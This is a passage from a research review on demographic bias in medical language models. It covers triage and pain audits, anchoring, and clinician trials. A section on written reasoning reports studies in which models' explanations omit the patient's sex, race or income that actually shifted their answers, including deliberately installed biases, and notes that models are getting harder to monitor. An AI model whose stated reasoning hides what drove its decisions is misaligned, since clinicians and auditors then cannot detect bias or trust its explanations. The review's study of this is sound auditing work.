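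Model X's flips almost cancel out. If rerunning its prompts unchanged alters 19% of the answers, changing the patient's sex has very little effect. Model X is too erratic to use for triage, but it doesn't disadvantage women as a group. Model Y flips far less often, but all 30 of its flips make the woman wait longer. If the flips were random, the chance of them all going the same way would be about two in a billion. An auditor who treated any flip rate below 5% as noise would fail Model X and pass Model Y.

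Neither measure shows which of the two levels was right. A flip shows that one version got less urgency than the other, but not whether either got less than the patient's condition warrants, which is what undertriage means.

### The first large audit

*Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar et al., 2025) is the audit that later ones usually use as their baseline. Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half synthetic, each written in 32 demographic versions. The models produced 1.7 million outputs about triage, testing, treatment and mental health assessment.

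*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' recommendations differed by patients' race, housing, income and LGBTQIA+ identity without medical justification. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this result as overtriage of marginalised groups, meaning that the models rated their cases as more urgent on the same clinical facts. Human triage, by contrast, tends to underestimate how urgent Black and Hispanic patients' cases are. Overtriage can still do harm by leading to needless tests and delaying care for sicker patients.

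### Five models in emergency triage

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), a later audit, focused on gender and on whether different prompts could reduce bias. Young and Matthews built 9,346 matched pairs from visits to a Boston emergency department. The two versions of each patient differed in gender and first name but had the same age, main complaint, vital signs, pain score and medicines. The records contained no names, so the researchers invented ones that fitted the patient's race.

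The audit, published in May 2026, collected 374,275 ratings from five models, each of which rated every case under four prompts. The first prompt asked for a level and a brief justification, the second asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the third told the model to ignore demographics. The fourth was the first prompt with the patient's name, age and gender hidden.

The table gives the flip rates for three of the prompts. The last column is calculated from the published flip rates and the ratio of flips in each direction. A positive number means the model assigned lower urgency to women more often than to men.

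| Model | Direct answer | Told to ignore demographics | Details hidden | Net difference, direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.7 points |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.3% | 11.9% | 4.4 points |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 34.3% | 13.5% | −0.5 points |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 38.1% | 4.8% | 0.5 points |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 48.9% | 63.5% | −1.8 points |

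When the models answered directly, the flip rates ranged from 9.9% to 43.8%. Young and Matthews had decided in advance to attribute any rate below 5% to random variation, so they concluded that all five models were sensitive to gender. But they measured random variation directly only for Gemini, where 2 of 499 repeated prompts (0.4%) produced a different level.

The column for hidden details shows roughly how often each model's answer flips by chance. With the name, age and gender removed, both prompts in a pair are identical, so any flips must be random. DeepSeek flipped on 11.9% of these identical pairs and on 12.0% of the pairs that differed in gender. Mistral's two rates are also close, and Nemotron flipped more often on identical pairs than on those that differed in gender. For these three models, the flip rate alone is no evidence of sensitivity to gender. The rate of random flips might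 be somewhat different when prompts include the patient's details, but it is clearly well above 5%.

DeepSeek's flips were nonetheless biased against women. It rated the woman as less urgent in roughly 765 pairs and the man as less urgent in roughly 355, a ratio of 2.15 (95% confidence interval 1.90 to 2.44). On identical text the ratio was 1.00, as expected from noise. The imbalance was greatest for chest pain, with 91 flips against women and 10 against men. Changing the gender words but keeping the first name still gave a ratio of 1.57. Swapping the name for another of the same gender gave 1.02.

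A more conventional check would not have revealed this, because at each triage level DeepSeek assigned, the hospital had admitted women and men at rates that differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. The commercial algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined would have passed a similar check.

### Hiding the details, or asking for fairness

Hiding the patient's name, age and gender cut Gemini's flips from 11.7% to 0.5%, largely because a model can't respond to a difference that the prompts no longer contain. Blinding's effect on accuracy is more useful to know. Young and Matthews compared the models' levels with those that hospital staff had assigned, using weighted kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Gemini's agreement barely fell (from 0.598 to 0.584), whereas Nemotron's dropped by about half (from 0.436 to 0.208). Some of that loss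 may come from hiding age, which clinicians need for triage.

Blinding also can't remove hints about who a patient is from the rest of the record, such as those that medicines and the wording of a complaint can give. A 2026 study by Ethan Zhang found that such hints triggered bias in triage models even without explicit labels. The EQUITRIAGE pairs can't measure this because both versions of a patient have the same medicines and wording.

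The fairness instruction told the models to use only clinical severity and to treat identical presentations identically. It reduced Gemini's net difference from 1.7 points to about 0.6 and barely affected DeepSeek's. But with GPT-4.1 Nano, it produced nearly four times as many flips and a new gap of about 4 points against men. Young and Matthews suggest that mentioning demographics may draw a model's attention to them. They did not measure a noise floor for this prompt, so some of the extra flips could also be random, but random variation would not favour women so consistently.

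Aljohani and colleagues also found instructions unreliable. Their prompt included a list of details for the models to ignore, including race, insurance and housing, but the models' ratings still changed when those details appeared.

### Asking for step-by-step reasoning

Before running any model, Young and Matthews predicted that chain-of-thought prompting would reduce flips but might make the models overestimate urgency. In the chain-of-thought prompt, they asked the model to identify the main complaint and how acute it was, evaluate abnormal vital signs, consider what resources the patient would need, and then assign a level.

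| Model | Flip rate, direct | Flip rate, step by step | Net difference, direct | Net difference, step by step | Agreement, direct | Agreement, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 11.6% | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.598 | 0.006 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 57.5% | 4.4 | 8.6 | 0.535 | 0.359 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 46.9% | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.496 | 0.366 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 46.9% | 0.5 | −3.5 | 0.458 | 0.268 |
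| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.9% | −1.8 | −3.4 | 0.436 | −0.017 |

Flips rose in four of the five models, and agreement with human triage fell in all five. Gemini's flip rate barely changed, but only because the model had put 93% of patients at level 1, so few ratings could differ between women and men.

More flips don't necessarily mean more bias, because longer responses leave more room for random variation, and nobody measured how often step-by-step answers flip by chance. The net differences are more informative. DeepSeek's roughly doubled, from 4.4 to 8.6 points, even though its ratio of flips against women to flips against men fell from 2.15 to 1.35 as flips in both directions became much more common. GPT-4.1 Nano went from nearly balanced to a gap of 3.5 points against men. The prompt therefore made triage less equal in at least two models, against women in DeepSeek and against men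 in GPT-4.1 Nano.

Young and Matthews propose that accuracy fell because of an "overtriage cascade", in which a model that has to go through risk factors one at a time treats each as a reason for more urgency. For the breathless woman, it would list a pulse of 112, an oxygen saturation of 92% and a recent operation, and raise the urgency level with each one. None of the four steps requires the model to look for findings that point to a less serious condition, whereas deliberate reflection requires the clinician to write down the evidence against each diagnosis.

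The proposal fits Gemini's results, but the researchers did not test it, and it explains the flips less well. A model that moved everyone to level 1 would have no flips. A weaker shift might leave more patients near the boundary between two levels, where a small change in the text could change the level they are given. Extraction errors also need to be ruled out. The prompt asked the model to give the level at the very end of its response, which could not exceed 1,024 tokens, or very roughly 750 words. If a response ran out of space, the program that extracted the level might have picked up another number, such as the "1" at the start of the list of steps.

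Chain of thought has reduced bias in at least one other setting. Kaneko and colleagues (2024) gave models lists of words and asked them to count the feminine and masculine ones. The lists also contained stereotyped occupations, which the models tended to wrongly count as feminine or masculine. Making the models label each word before counting reduced these mistakes.

Young and Matthews conclude that the effect of prompted reasoning on fairness depends on the task. The content of the steps probably matters too. In the counting task, each step checked the judgment that the stereotype distorted, while the triage steps never mentioned gender. Similarly, in the experiments on clinicians, a relevant list of diagnoses helped more than a general request to reconsider. A triage prompt that asked for reassuring findings or gave the usual share of patients at each level might do better than the one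 in this audit.

### Models trained to reason

Results from prompted reasoning may not apply to models trained to reason, and EQUITRIAGE classifies all five of its models as ordinary ones.

In a November 2026 audit, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews tested trained reasoning more directly by running the same models with reasoning on and off. They had 17 models rate patients' pain and decide whether to offer opioids, using six cases of acute pain drafted with an AI model and 50 cases from Q-Pain, a public set written by a clinician. Each patient appeared as a man and a woman of each of four races, with the identity either stated or implied by a name. The researchers compared the responses for every other identity with those for a White man in the same case. Counting different settings of the same model separately, they tested 24 configurations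 and collected 58,080 responses.

None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. In the Q-Pain cases, pain ratings differed by at most about a quarter of a point on a 0-to-10 scale. Changing the patient's identity altered answers more often than rerunning the same prompt did, by a median of 0.5 percentage points.

The results on opioids are less reassuring because the audit could not exclude differences of up to 16 percentage points in how often some models offered them. A gap as small as the 1.5 points between white and Black patients with back pain could affect many people, but the audit had little chance of detecting it.

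Six comparisons passed a weaker correction that counted only the tests within one model, prompt style and outcome. In all six, the model rated a Black patient's pain higher than the White man's or offered the Black patient opioids more often. These differences are small and in the opposite direction to the usual disparity in human care. Young and Matthews suggest that training may have taught models to respond carefully to an explicit racial label, but they did not test this.

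Reasoning changed how the models treated patients overall more than it changed the differences between groups. With reasoning on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rated pain 0.35 to 0.38 points higher in the Q-Pain cases and offered opioids 9 to 13 percentage points less often. The larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss rated pain higher by a similar amount when set to reason at length, and offered opioids 8 percentage points less often. One small model, Qwen3.6 35B, instead rated pain lower with reasoning on.

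DeepSeek's results also show how reasoning can expose a gap. With reasoning off, it offered the White man opioids in 97% of responses, which left little room for a higher rate for anyone else. With reasoning on and race stated, that rate fell to 84%, and it offered opioids to Black men and women about 10 percentage points more often than to him. The increase in the gap for Black women just missed statistical significance (P = 0.058). These tests give no sign that reasoning makes treatment more equal and no consistent sign that it makes treatment less equal.

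The three proprietary models in the audit (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) are all among their makers' smaller models, and they ran only with reasoning off. The comparison of reasoning settings therefore covers only models with publicly available weights.

The choice of model affected the recommended opioid dose much more than the patient's identity did. For the same White man, one small model recommended the high dose in 6% of responses and another in 93%. Two copies of Gemma 3 12B, run with different numerical precision and software, differed by about a quarter in how often they recommended the high dose. An audit of one version may therefore reveal little about the version a hospital installs.

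### Where other audits agree

Aljohani and colleagues tested how ten open models triage children, using 352 real emergency visits. Each model rated each case first as written, then with one line added about the child's background, such as needing an interpreter. They also ran each model five times on the unmodified cases, and excluded one model because it gave the same answer in all five runs for only 3.7% of the children.

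Because the original case had no background line, some of the changes came just from adding text. Adding the line "English" changed 19% of the ratings from Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model. It makes more sense to compare the added lines with each other, as in this table for the same model.

| Added line | Rating became less urgent | Rating became more urgent |
|---|---|---|
| English | 14.2% | 4.8% |
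| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.1% |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 2.6% | 15.6% |
| White | 8.8% | 7.1% |
| Black | 10.5% | 8.5% |

The two housing lines changed almost the same share of ratings, but in opposite directions. An audit that reported only flip rates would have missed this difference. The race line "Black" changed more ratings than "White", but the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out, much like Model X's.

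This model gave more urgency to children who needed an interpreter or lacked stable housing, consistent with the overtriage of marginalised groups that Omar and colleagues found. By contrast, a triage study by Jarrett and colleagues, cited in the pain audit, used patients' real outcomes to judge which changes in priority were harmful. It found that homelessness, substance use and a psychiatric history caused harmful changes, while race, language and insurance did not.

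Neither size nor medical training made the models reliably stable. A 27-billion-parameter version of Google's medical model MedGemma and the larger gpt-oss each changed about 41% of their ratings across all the added lines, even though both had given identical answers in all five reruns. A noise floor of zero shows only that a model is consistent on identical text, but it may still react to any irrelevant sentence. Adding an irrelevant line, such as one about the weather, would give a better baseline.

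Training on the task itself helped most. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B further on descriptions of patients with triage levels attached, and its rate of changes fell from 16.0% to 5.3%. To check that the model had not simply learned to ignore added lines, they added one reporting that the child was having a seizure, and the trained model raised the urgency in every case.

Audits that don't measure how often answers change when the same prompt is repeated tend to report large effects that are hard to interpret. In *Beyond Accuracy* (September 2026), Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi put a phrase giving the patient's race and sex before 150 medical exam questions. Across six models, the answer differed from the original in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons, or 20.3%. But the models ran at a setting that deliberately varies their answers, and the study doesn't report how often answers changed when the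 question stayed the same. The added phrase also gave some patients a default age of 45, and one question described the same patient as both a 45-year-old white man and a 25-year-old woman, which could confuse a model.

Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, avoided contradictions of that kind by writing 50 cases in which sex should not affect the initial diagnosis. Four models each listed five likely diagnoses, ten times for each version of a case. The combined lists for women and men differed by at least one diagnosis in 58% to 78% of cases, depending on the model. The study did not compare two sets of lists for the same sex, so random variation accounts for an unknown part of the difference. Overlap between the lists fell when the researchers increased the models' randomness.

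Another of their tests gives clearer evidence of stereotypes. When a case did not mention the patient's sex and the four models had to guess it, they all guessed male for every cardiology case and female for every psychiatry case. When they were allowed to decline, they usually did, but their diagnoses still differed when the prompt stated the patient's sex.

The pain audit shows why auditors should use several names for each group. Gemma 3 12B appeared to rate everyone else's pain slightly higher than a White man's, but nearly all of the difference came from one of the two White men's names, Greg Baker. The other, Todd Walsh, got about the same ratings as everyone else. If Young and Matthews had used only Greg Baker, they might have reported the effect of one name as a bias against White men.

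### Anchoring and other biases in models

Models also make mistakes that resemble clinicians' cognitive biases. In a pilot for the pain audit, the cases included the patient's own pain score. Two of the four models just repeated that score every time, and the other two did so in 83% and 61% of responses. A comparison based on these cases would have found equal treatment only because the models were not assessing the patients, so Young and Matthews removed the scores.

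Srirag and colleagues studied anchoring in conversations between triage nurses and patients. They tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on 425 conversations that a language model generated from real records and 50 that clinicians wrote. Each model rated the patient's urgency after the first four turns, which contain the main complaint, and again at four later points.

Given a complete written record, the models agreed moderately well with the correct levels (weighted kappa 0.59 to 0.70). They did worse in conversations, and their ratings generally stopped improving after the first four turns. Removing those turns changed agreement at every later point, while removing later ones made almost no difference. When allowed to wait before deciding, three experienced clinicians reached a kappa of 0.89 to 0.94 on a sample of 50 conversations, while the best model reached 0.295.

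The models could infer the main complaint from the later turns, and the two models asked to list warning signs found more of them in sicker patients, so they had not simply missed the later information. But in the four models where the researchers could measure it, the probability assigned to the correct level fell as the conversation continued, ending at between about a half and a sixth of its initial value on a geometric average. Because the models adjusted in the wrong direction, this looks more like a failure to combine evidence than like human anchoring, in which people usually adjust too little in the right direction.

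Switching on the models' trained reasoning did not solve the problem. One small model improved slightly, and four of the six did worse than when answering directly. Another prompt, which told the models to extract the clinical facts and then plan how to apply the triage rules, worked no better. Young and Matthews also cite *LLM reasoning does not protect against clinical cognitive biases*, a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues of exam questions designed to induce such biases.

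Anchoring could affect groups unequally even if a model ignored demographics. The breathless woman's triage note mentions anxiety and panic attacks. If nurses write such notes more often about women, a model that relies on the opening complaint will undertriage more women. A counterfactual audit would not detect this, because the invented man would have the same note. Srirag and colleagues did not vary the patients' demographics, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

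### When a different answer is justified

A flip is an error only if the changed detail should not have affected the answer. For example, changing a patient with lower abdominal pain from a woman to a man can rightly change the answer, because it rules out an ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo grows outside the womb. For this reason, Young and Matthews excluded pregnancies and conditions of the reproductive organs from their pairs.

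Aljohani and colleagues give a useful rule for triage. Race, language, insurance, income and housing should not change a patient's urgency unless they alter how severe the illness is or what history is available. Other details, such as a recent hospital stay or concerns about safety at home, may justify more urgency. Qwen2.5-7B increased the urgency for 33% of the children when the prompt included a line about safety concerns at home, and a careful nurse might have done the same for some of them.

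Needing an interpreter is a borderline case under this rule. Language does not make a child sicker, but a doctor who cannot get a reliable history has reason to be cautious. The extra urgency the model gave these children might therefore be sensible, while giving them less urgency would be harder to defend.

It is hard to tell whether DeepSeek's lower urgency for women with chest pain is medically justified. Heart attacks are rarer in women than in men of the same age, but triage also has to account for the harm of waiting, and clinicians already misdiagnose heart attacks more often in women. Differences in how common heart disease is also don't fit the pattern by age well. The gap between the sexes narrows in old age, yet Gemini's flips went against women most strongly among patients aged 65 and over (a ratio of 2.13, compared with 0.91 among those under 45). Those ratios cover all complaints,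 so they don't settle the question for chest pain. Auditors could avoid much of this argument by writing down, before the test, which differences medical evidence would justify and in which direction.

Giving the same answer for both patients can also be wrong. Pulse oximeters tend to read too high on darker skin, so the same reading can mean a lower oxygen level in a Black patient than in a white one. A model that accounted for this would treat the Black patient as more urgent, and a counterfactual audit would count its answer as a flip.

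## Whether an AI's written reasoning reveals bias

A counterfactual audit needs many matched pairs, but a clinician sees one patient and one answer. If the model shows its reasoning, the clinician might notice an improper use of the patient's race, sex or income, and an auditor could search thousands of responses for the same problem. Both checks fail if the reasoning is unfaithful and leaves out what determined the answer.

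Suppose a model gives the invented woman with a blood clot a low urgency level, and its explanation lists her past panic attacks, lack of fever and clear lungs. These details are all true, and none of them mentions her sex. If the model would have given a man with the same notes a higher level, her sex affected the answer, but a reader couldn't tell from the explanation.

### Measuring faithfulness

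In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) developed a way to measure how faithfully a model's explanations reflect what influences its answers. For each fact in a question, such as a patient's age or main symptom, they estimate how much the model's answers change when only that fact changes, and how often its explanations cite the fact as a reason. They define faithfulness as the correlation between the two, so a faithful model cites facts with large effects more often than facts with small ones.

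In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chose a 26-year-old woman over a 54-year-old man for a nursing job in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the 26-year-old, now a man, only 30% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality but never gender. In one, it praised the younger woman's problem-solving, and in another, after the swap, it praised the older woman's experience.

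Matton and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that some explanations of medical answers misrepresented which evidence had influenced those answers. These models are now old, but the method can be applied to any model.

A single correlation can still hide an important omission, because a model could accurately describe the role of nine clinical facts and leave out the role of race. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) uses a narrower concept, "unverbalized bias", which is a bias that consistently shifts a model's decisions in one direction but never appears in its reasoning as a justification. Under this definition, a model that writes that race was "not a factor" has mentioned race, even if the statement is false. That makes sense for an audit, since a reader who sees the statement at least knows to check whether race affected the decision.

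### Advice that changed with the ZIP code

Wong (2026), in *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three models the same patient message describing two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision and morning nausea. These symptoms can mean dangerous pressure inside the skull and need urgent assessment in any patient. One set of prompts added only a ZIP code from one of six pairs of richer and poorer areas. In the New York pair, the median household incomes were $158,677 and $24,086.

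Gemini 3.5 Flash recommended the emergency department in 75.1% of responses for the poorer ZIP codes and 63.7% for the richer ones, a gap of 11.4 points. The poorer ZIP code had the higher rate in all six pairs. Wong examined 2,100 Gemini responses to prompts containing a ZIP code, and none mentioned the code, location, income, cost or access to care. (The six pairs account for only 1,800 of these, and Wong does not explain the other 300.) The explanations repeated the same warning signs whatever Gemini recommended.

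Wong suggests that Gemini treats a poorer address as a sign that the patient won't get a follow-up appointment, but this is a guess based on the direction of the gap. A clinician might reasonably send such a patient to the emergency department, which in the United States must treat people who cannot pay. But the clinician could first ask about the patient's circumstances, and would normally explain the recommendation. Concerns about access to follow-up care also can't justify the advice to richer patients, because all of them needed urgent assessment. Gemini failed to recommend the emergency department to them in 28% to 42% of responses, depending on the ZIP code.

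Other prompts stated the patient's circumstances outright. Gemini's referral rate was 23% for a patient living in "one of the nicer postcodes" and 73% for one in public housing, with 30 responses for each. Its average severity rating stayed between 7.8 and 8.0 out of 10 throughout, so checking that rating would not have revealed the difference either.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini also referred more patients when prompts described them as poorer, but the ZIP code had no reliable effect on either model. Wong concludes that only Gemini acted on income it had to infer. But the other two models' advice may have had no room to change. Their published gaps and P values are consistent with each other only if each model gave the same advice to about 98% of patients or more, presumably to go to the emergency department.

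Wong also tried a short instruction to ignore occupation, insurance and address and to rate urgency by the worst plausible cause. It cut Gemini's average gap from 11.4 to 5.8 points but widened the gap in the Bay Area pair, Palo Alto and East Oakland. With 150 responses per ZIP code, the gap for a single pair has a margin of error of about 11 points, so chance could explain the widening. The average improvement is also ambiguous, because rating urgency by the worst plausible cause should raise referrals for everyone, which can shrink a gap even if the model still responds to the address.

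The study covers only one set of symptoms. Its output format also put the reasoning after the recommended action, so Wong examined explanations of choices already made. A chain of thought written before the answer could, in principle, be more faithful.

### Editing the chain of thought

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a medical chain of thought determines the answer that follows it. They gave 14 models multiple-choice medical questions and made 30 kinds of edit, some to the model's reasoning and some to the question.

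Each edit cut the model's written reasoning short, deleted a step, replaced a decisive word, reordered the steps or inserted filler, and the model then continued to an answer. If the answers depended on the written steps, the edits should have made the models less accurate. But the median change in accuracy was about zero, and 11 of the 14 models stayed within 1.6 percentage points of their original score. Nine open models also did about as well without writing any steps, with a median difference of 0.4 points.

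The edits to the questions changed clinical details. For example, "reports fever" became "does not report fever", "mild" became "severe", or the patient's age or sex changed. The researchers then checked whether the model's new reasoning mentioned the change and whether its answer was different. The table covers the 11 models for which they had the reasoning text. Two of its figures come from subtraction.

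| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning did not mention the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

Keeping the same answer was usually reasonable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged that the original answer remained defensible in 98.5% of them. But the reasoning often described a different question from the one asked. When the researchers changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", Llama 3.1 8B still wrote about the acute form.

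The 16.6% matters more for detecting bias, because in those cases the answer changed but the reasoning did not mention the edit. Only about 15% of all changed answers came with reasoning that mentioned it. However, the models changed their answers about as readily after harmless edits, so many of the unexplained changes probably came from the models' instability rather than hidden use of the new fact. Both clinicians still judged 10 of the 75 changed answers they examined to be harmful, including one in which the rating for a patient who appeared to have sepsis changed to non-urgent after a demographic swap.

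Xu and colleagues call the reasoning "decorative", meaning it does not drive the final answer. This is a weaker criticism than calling it unfaithful, which would also mean that it misdescribes what did drive the answer. Decorative reasoning might still be accurate and might help a reader check the answer.

Even the weaker conclusion has limits. The researchers left the question visible when they damaged the reasoning, so a model could detect a bad step and work out the answer again. Its accuracy could then stay high even if it normally relied on the written steps. The models may also have memorised some of these public exam questions, which would let them answer without reasoning. Most of the models were small, and the researchers had not stored the reasoning of the three proprietary ones. The demographic edits covered age and sex but not race or income.

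### Comparing reasoning across pronouns

Auditors can also compare the reasoning that a model writes for different patients. *MEDEQUALQA* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) did this with GPT-4.1 and 2,000 medical questions. Each question had three versions: the original, one with "he" and "she" swapped, and one with "they". The researchers also removed one decisive clinical finding at a time, which produced about 23,000 cases per version.

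They compared the texts with a standard measure of similarity. A program converts each text into a long list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, called a vector, and calculates the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Texts with the same meaning should score close to 1. The average score for each pair of versions was 0.84 to 0.86, and one comparison in 20 scored below about 0.73 to 0.75. Ghosh and colleagues read a sample of the comparisons near that low end. In some, GPT-4.1 gave the same diagnosis but treated a different finding as decisive, put the steps in a different order, or left out a test or treatment.

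It is unclear how much the pronouns contributed to this. The study does not report how much GPT-4.1 varies on identical prompts, and it may vary just as much. The score also has no direction, and swapping pronouns turned some women into men and some men into women, so the averages cannot show whether either sex got worse reasoning.

Text similarity scores can miss opposite clinical recommendations, the difference that matters most to a patient. "Embolism is likely, so order a scan" and "embolism is unlikely, so do not order a scan" may score high because they use nearly the same words about the same subject. Two versions of the same argument may score lower if they are worded differently. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can overlook differences in clinical argument.

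In Wong's results, Gemini wrote nearly identical explanations for patients from richer and poorer areas but gave them different advice. Checking only whether the explanations were similar would have missed the difference in advice.

### Biases installed on purpose

Auditors don't know in advance which biases an ordinary model has. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, avoided this by training known biases into Llama 3.1 8B. Some versions learned to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, some to choose aggressive treatment for young patients, and some to choose low doses for Asian patients. The training examples contained only answers, so any reasoning style came from the original model.

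The researchers then asked 163 successfully biased versions to think step by step. Another language model judged whether the reasoning behind each biased answer explicitly used the patient's race, sex or age.

| Installed bias | Versions | Original model's rate of choosing that answer | Biased answers whose reasoning used the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low dose for Asian patients | 61 | 26% | 79% |
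| Rheumatoid arthritis in women | 59 | 4% | 44% |
| Aggressive treatment for young patients | 43 | 30% | 9% |

These percentages need adjustment because a model can choose the biased answer for reasons unrelated to its training. The original model chose aggressive treatment for 30% of the young patients, and a version had to reach 60% to count as biased, so up to half of a biased version's aggressive-treatment answers might have had nothing to do with the training. Faithful reasoning would still have mentioned age in roughly half of those answers or more, far above 9%. The original model rarely chose rheumatoid arthritis, so the training must have caused nearly all of the rheumatoid arthritis answers, yet the reasoning left out the patient's sex more than half the time.

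Wang and colleagues also had an AI auditor try to discover each bias from ten sample answers and its own questions to the model. It did best on race and worst on age, and it tended to do better on biases that the reasoning used more often (a rank correlation of 0.79). Tools for examining or altering the model's internal activity helped the auditor find the race bias but not the age bias. An auditor that relies on written reasoning will tend to find the biases that are explicit in it.

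A bias can be easy to accept even when the written reasoning states it. One version chose the lowest dose for a 35-year-old Asian man and wrote that genetic differences might affect his metabolism. Ancestry does matter for some drugs, so a busy clinician could mistake this for a valid pharmacological reason.

Biases that models learn from medical writing may behave differently from these artificial ones. A model might learn a stereotype together with its usual justification, which could make the bias more visible in the text or just more persuasive.

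### Sound reasoning with a biased answer

Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) found in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* that checking whether a model's reasoning is logical is a poor way to detect bias. They tested five open models on questions about gender stereotypes outside medicine. Every question lacked the information needed to choose a person or group, so the right answer was always some form of "cannot be determined".

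Three of the researchers labelled 257 chains of thought by hand, then trained classifiers to label another 27,308. Biased answers came with logically coherent reasoning about as often as correct ones did. Only some of the biased answers came with openly biased statements. In other cases, the model contradicted its own reasoning, replaced details in the question, exploited the question's grammar or appealed to an outside authority.

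Coherence is a low standard because a coherent argument can start from a stereotype. For the breathless woman, a model could write that chest tightness in women with previous panic attacks is usually anxiety, that this patient is a woman who has had panic attacks, and that anxiety is therefore the most likely diagnosis. The conclusion follows well enough from the premises, but the argument ignores her low oxygen and recent operation.

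Step-by-step prompting had mixed effects on the answers. On one set of questions, it increased how often Llama 3 8B correctly declined to choose, from 43% to 76%. On another, it lowered the same rate for QwQ, a reasoning model, from 85% to 68%.

The models made openly biased statements only in response to the newest of the four question sets. Pearman and colleagues suspect that the older sets were in the training data and that the models learned to decline those questions. If so, an auditor who relies on well-known public tests will see reasoning with less open bias than the same model would write about an unfamiliar case.

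### What visible reasoning can expose

These failures are not a good reason to hide the reasoning. When the reasoning cites race, an auditor has something specific to test, although reasoning that doesn't mention race is only weak evidence that race played no part. In Wang's experiment, the reasoning would have pointed an auditor to the dosing bias in most of the biased answers.

Written reasoning can also expose factual errors, whether or not it determines the answer. For example, anyone who compares Llama's response with the question can see its mistake about mountain sickness. Clinicians may not catch such errors in practice, however.

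The written reasoning can also affect care by itself. Purkayastha and colleagues warn that a model given a patient's demographics may add assumptions about their lifestyle, their sensitivity to pain or whether they take their medicine, even when its answer stays the same. If a clinician copies such a sentence into the record, it may mislead the next doctor, as the note about panic attacks did in the invented case. Auditors therefore need to examine the explanation as well as the answer.

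*Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (2026) gives an example of a model's text helping to explain its wrong answer. The study tested 47 models on medical questions with an added instruction about diversity, equity and inclusion. Some responses gave the patient a demographic characteristic that the question had not mentioned, at an average rate of 19% among nine models specialised for medicine. In one thyroid case, a model given a neutral instruction correctly diagnosed silent thyroiditis. With the diversity instruction, it brought up demographic groups and wrongly diagnosed Hashimoto's thyroiditis. An audit that stored only the answers would have recorded the error without this clue to its cause.

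The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their steps, so visible reasoning may become less informative as models improve.

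## Trials of clinicians working with AI

In the few trials that have compared patient groups, AI advice left one gap unchanged, widened another and created a third. These trials test how clinicians use a model's advice, which an audit of the model alone cannot do. Clinicians accept only some of the advice, so they may correct a biased answer, but they may also make care less equal by following fair advice more readily for one group than for another.

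### Chest pain with advice from GPT-4

*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reused the videos from the chest-pain experiment by Centola and colleagues. The researchers recruited 50 physicians through Stanford University email lists and randomly assigned half to watch the video of the white man and half the video of the Black woman. Each physician answered four multiple-choice questions about triage, risk and treatment, using any reference source except a language model. After each answer, they received advice from GPT-4 and could change the answer. For the first two questions, everyone read the same advice, generated in advance. For the last two, the physicians questioned the model themselves.

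After the advice, physicians' accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the white man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman. The gap was 16 percentage points before the advice and 15 after, and the two gains did not differ detectably (P = 0.88). Physicians were more accurate for the Black woman even before the advice, whereas in the original experiment clinicians had recommended the right care less often for her. Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching them on a video call, or that bias in medical decisions may not be consistent.

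The trial does not show that AI advice is harmless to equity. With only 25 physicians per patient, the margin of error around the difference in gains was probably between 6 and 12 points, judging from the published P values. The gap could therefore have changed by several points without being detected. It did grow in relative terms. Before the advice, physicians got 53% of answers wrong for the white man and 37% for the Black woman, a ratio of 1.4. Afterwards they got 35% and 20% wrong, a ratio of 1.75.

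The trial also had little chance of exposing harm from biased advice, because GPT-4's advice on this case was not biased. Its suggestions stayed the same when the researchers prompted it repeatedly, with and without the patient's race and sex. Another model, or GPT-4 on another complaint, might give different advice about two patients, as Gemini did for headaches in richer and poorer ZIP codes, and a single case with one actor per group cannot rule this out. The trial also could not show whether AI advice helps patients from groups that usually get worse care catch up, because the patient from those groups started ahead.

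Even the result for this one case may not last. By May 2024, the same prompts sometimes led GPT-4 to recommend a stress test within two to three days instead of the correct answer, the emergency department.

### Skin disease on light and dark skin

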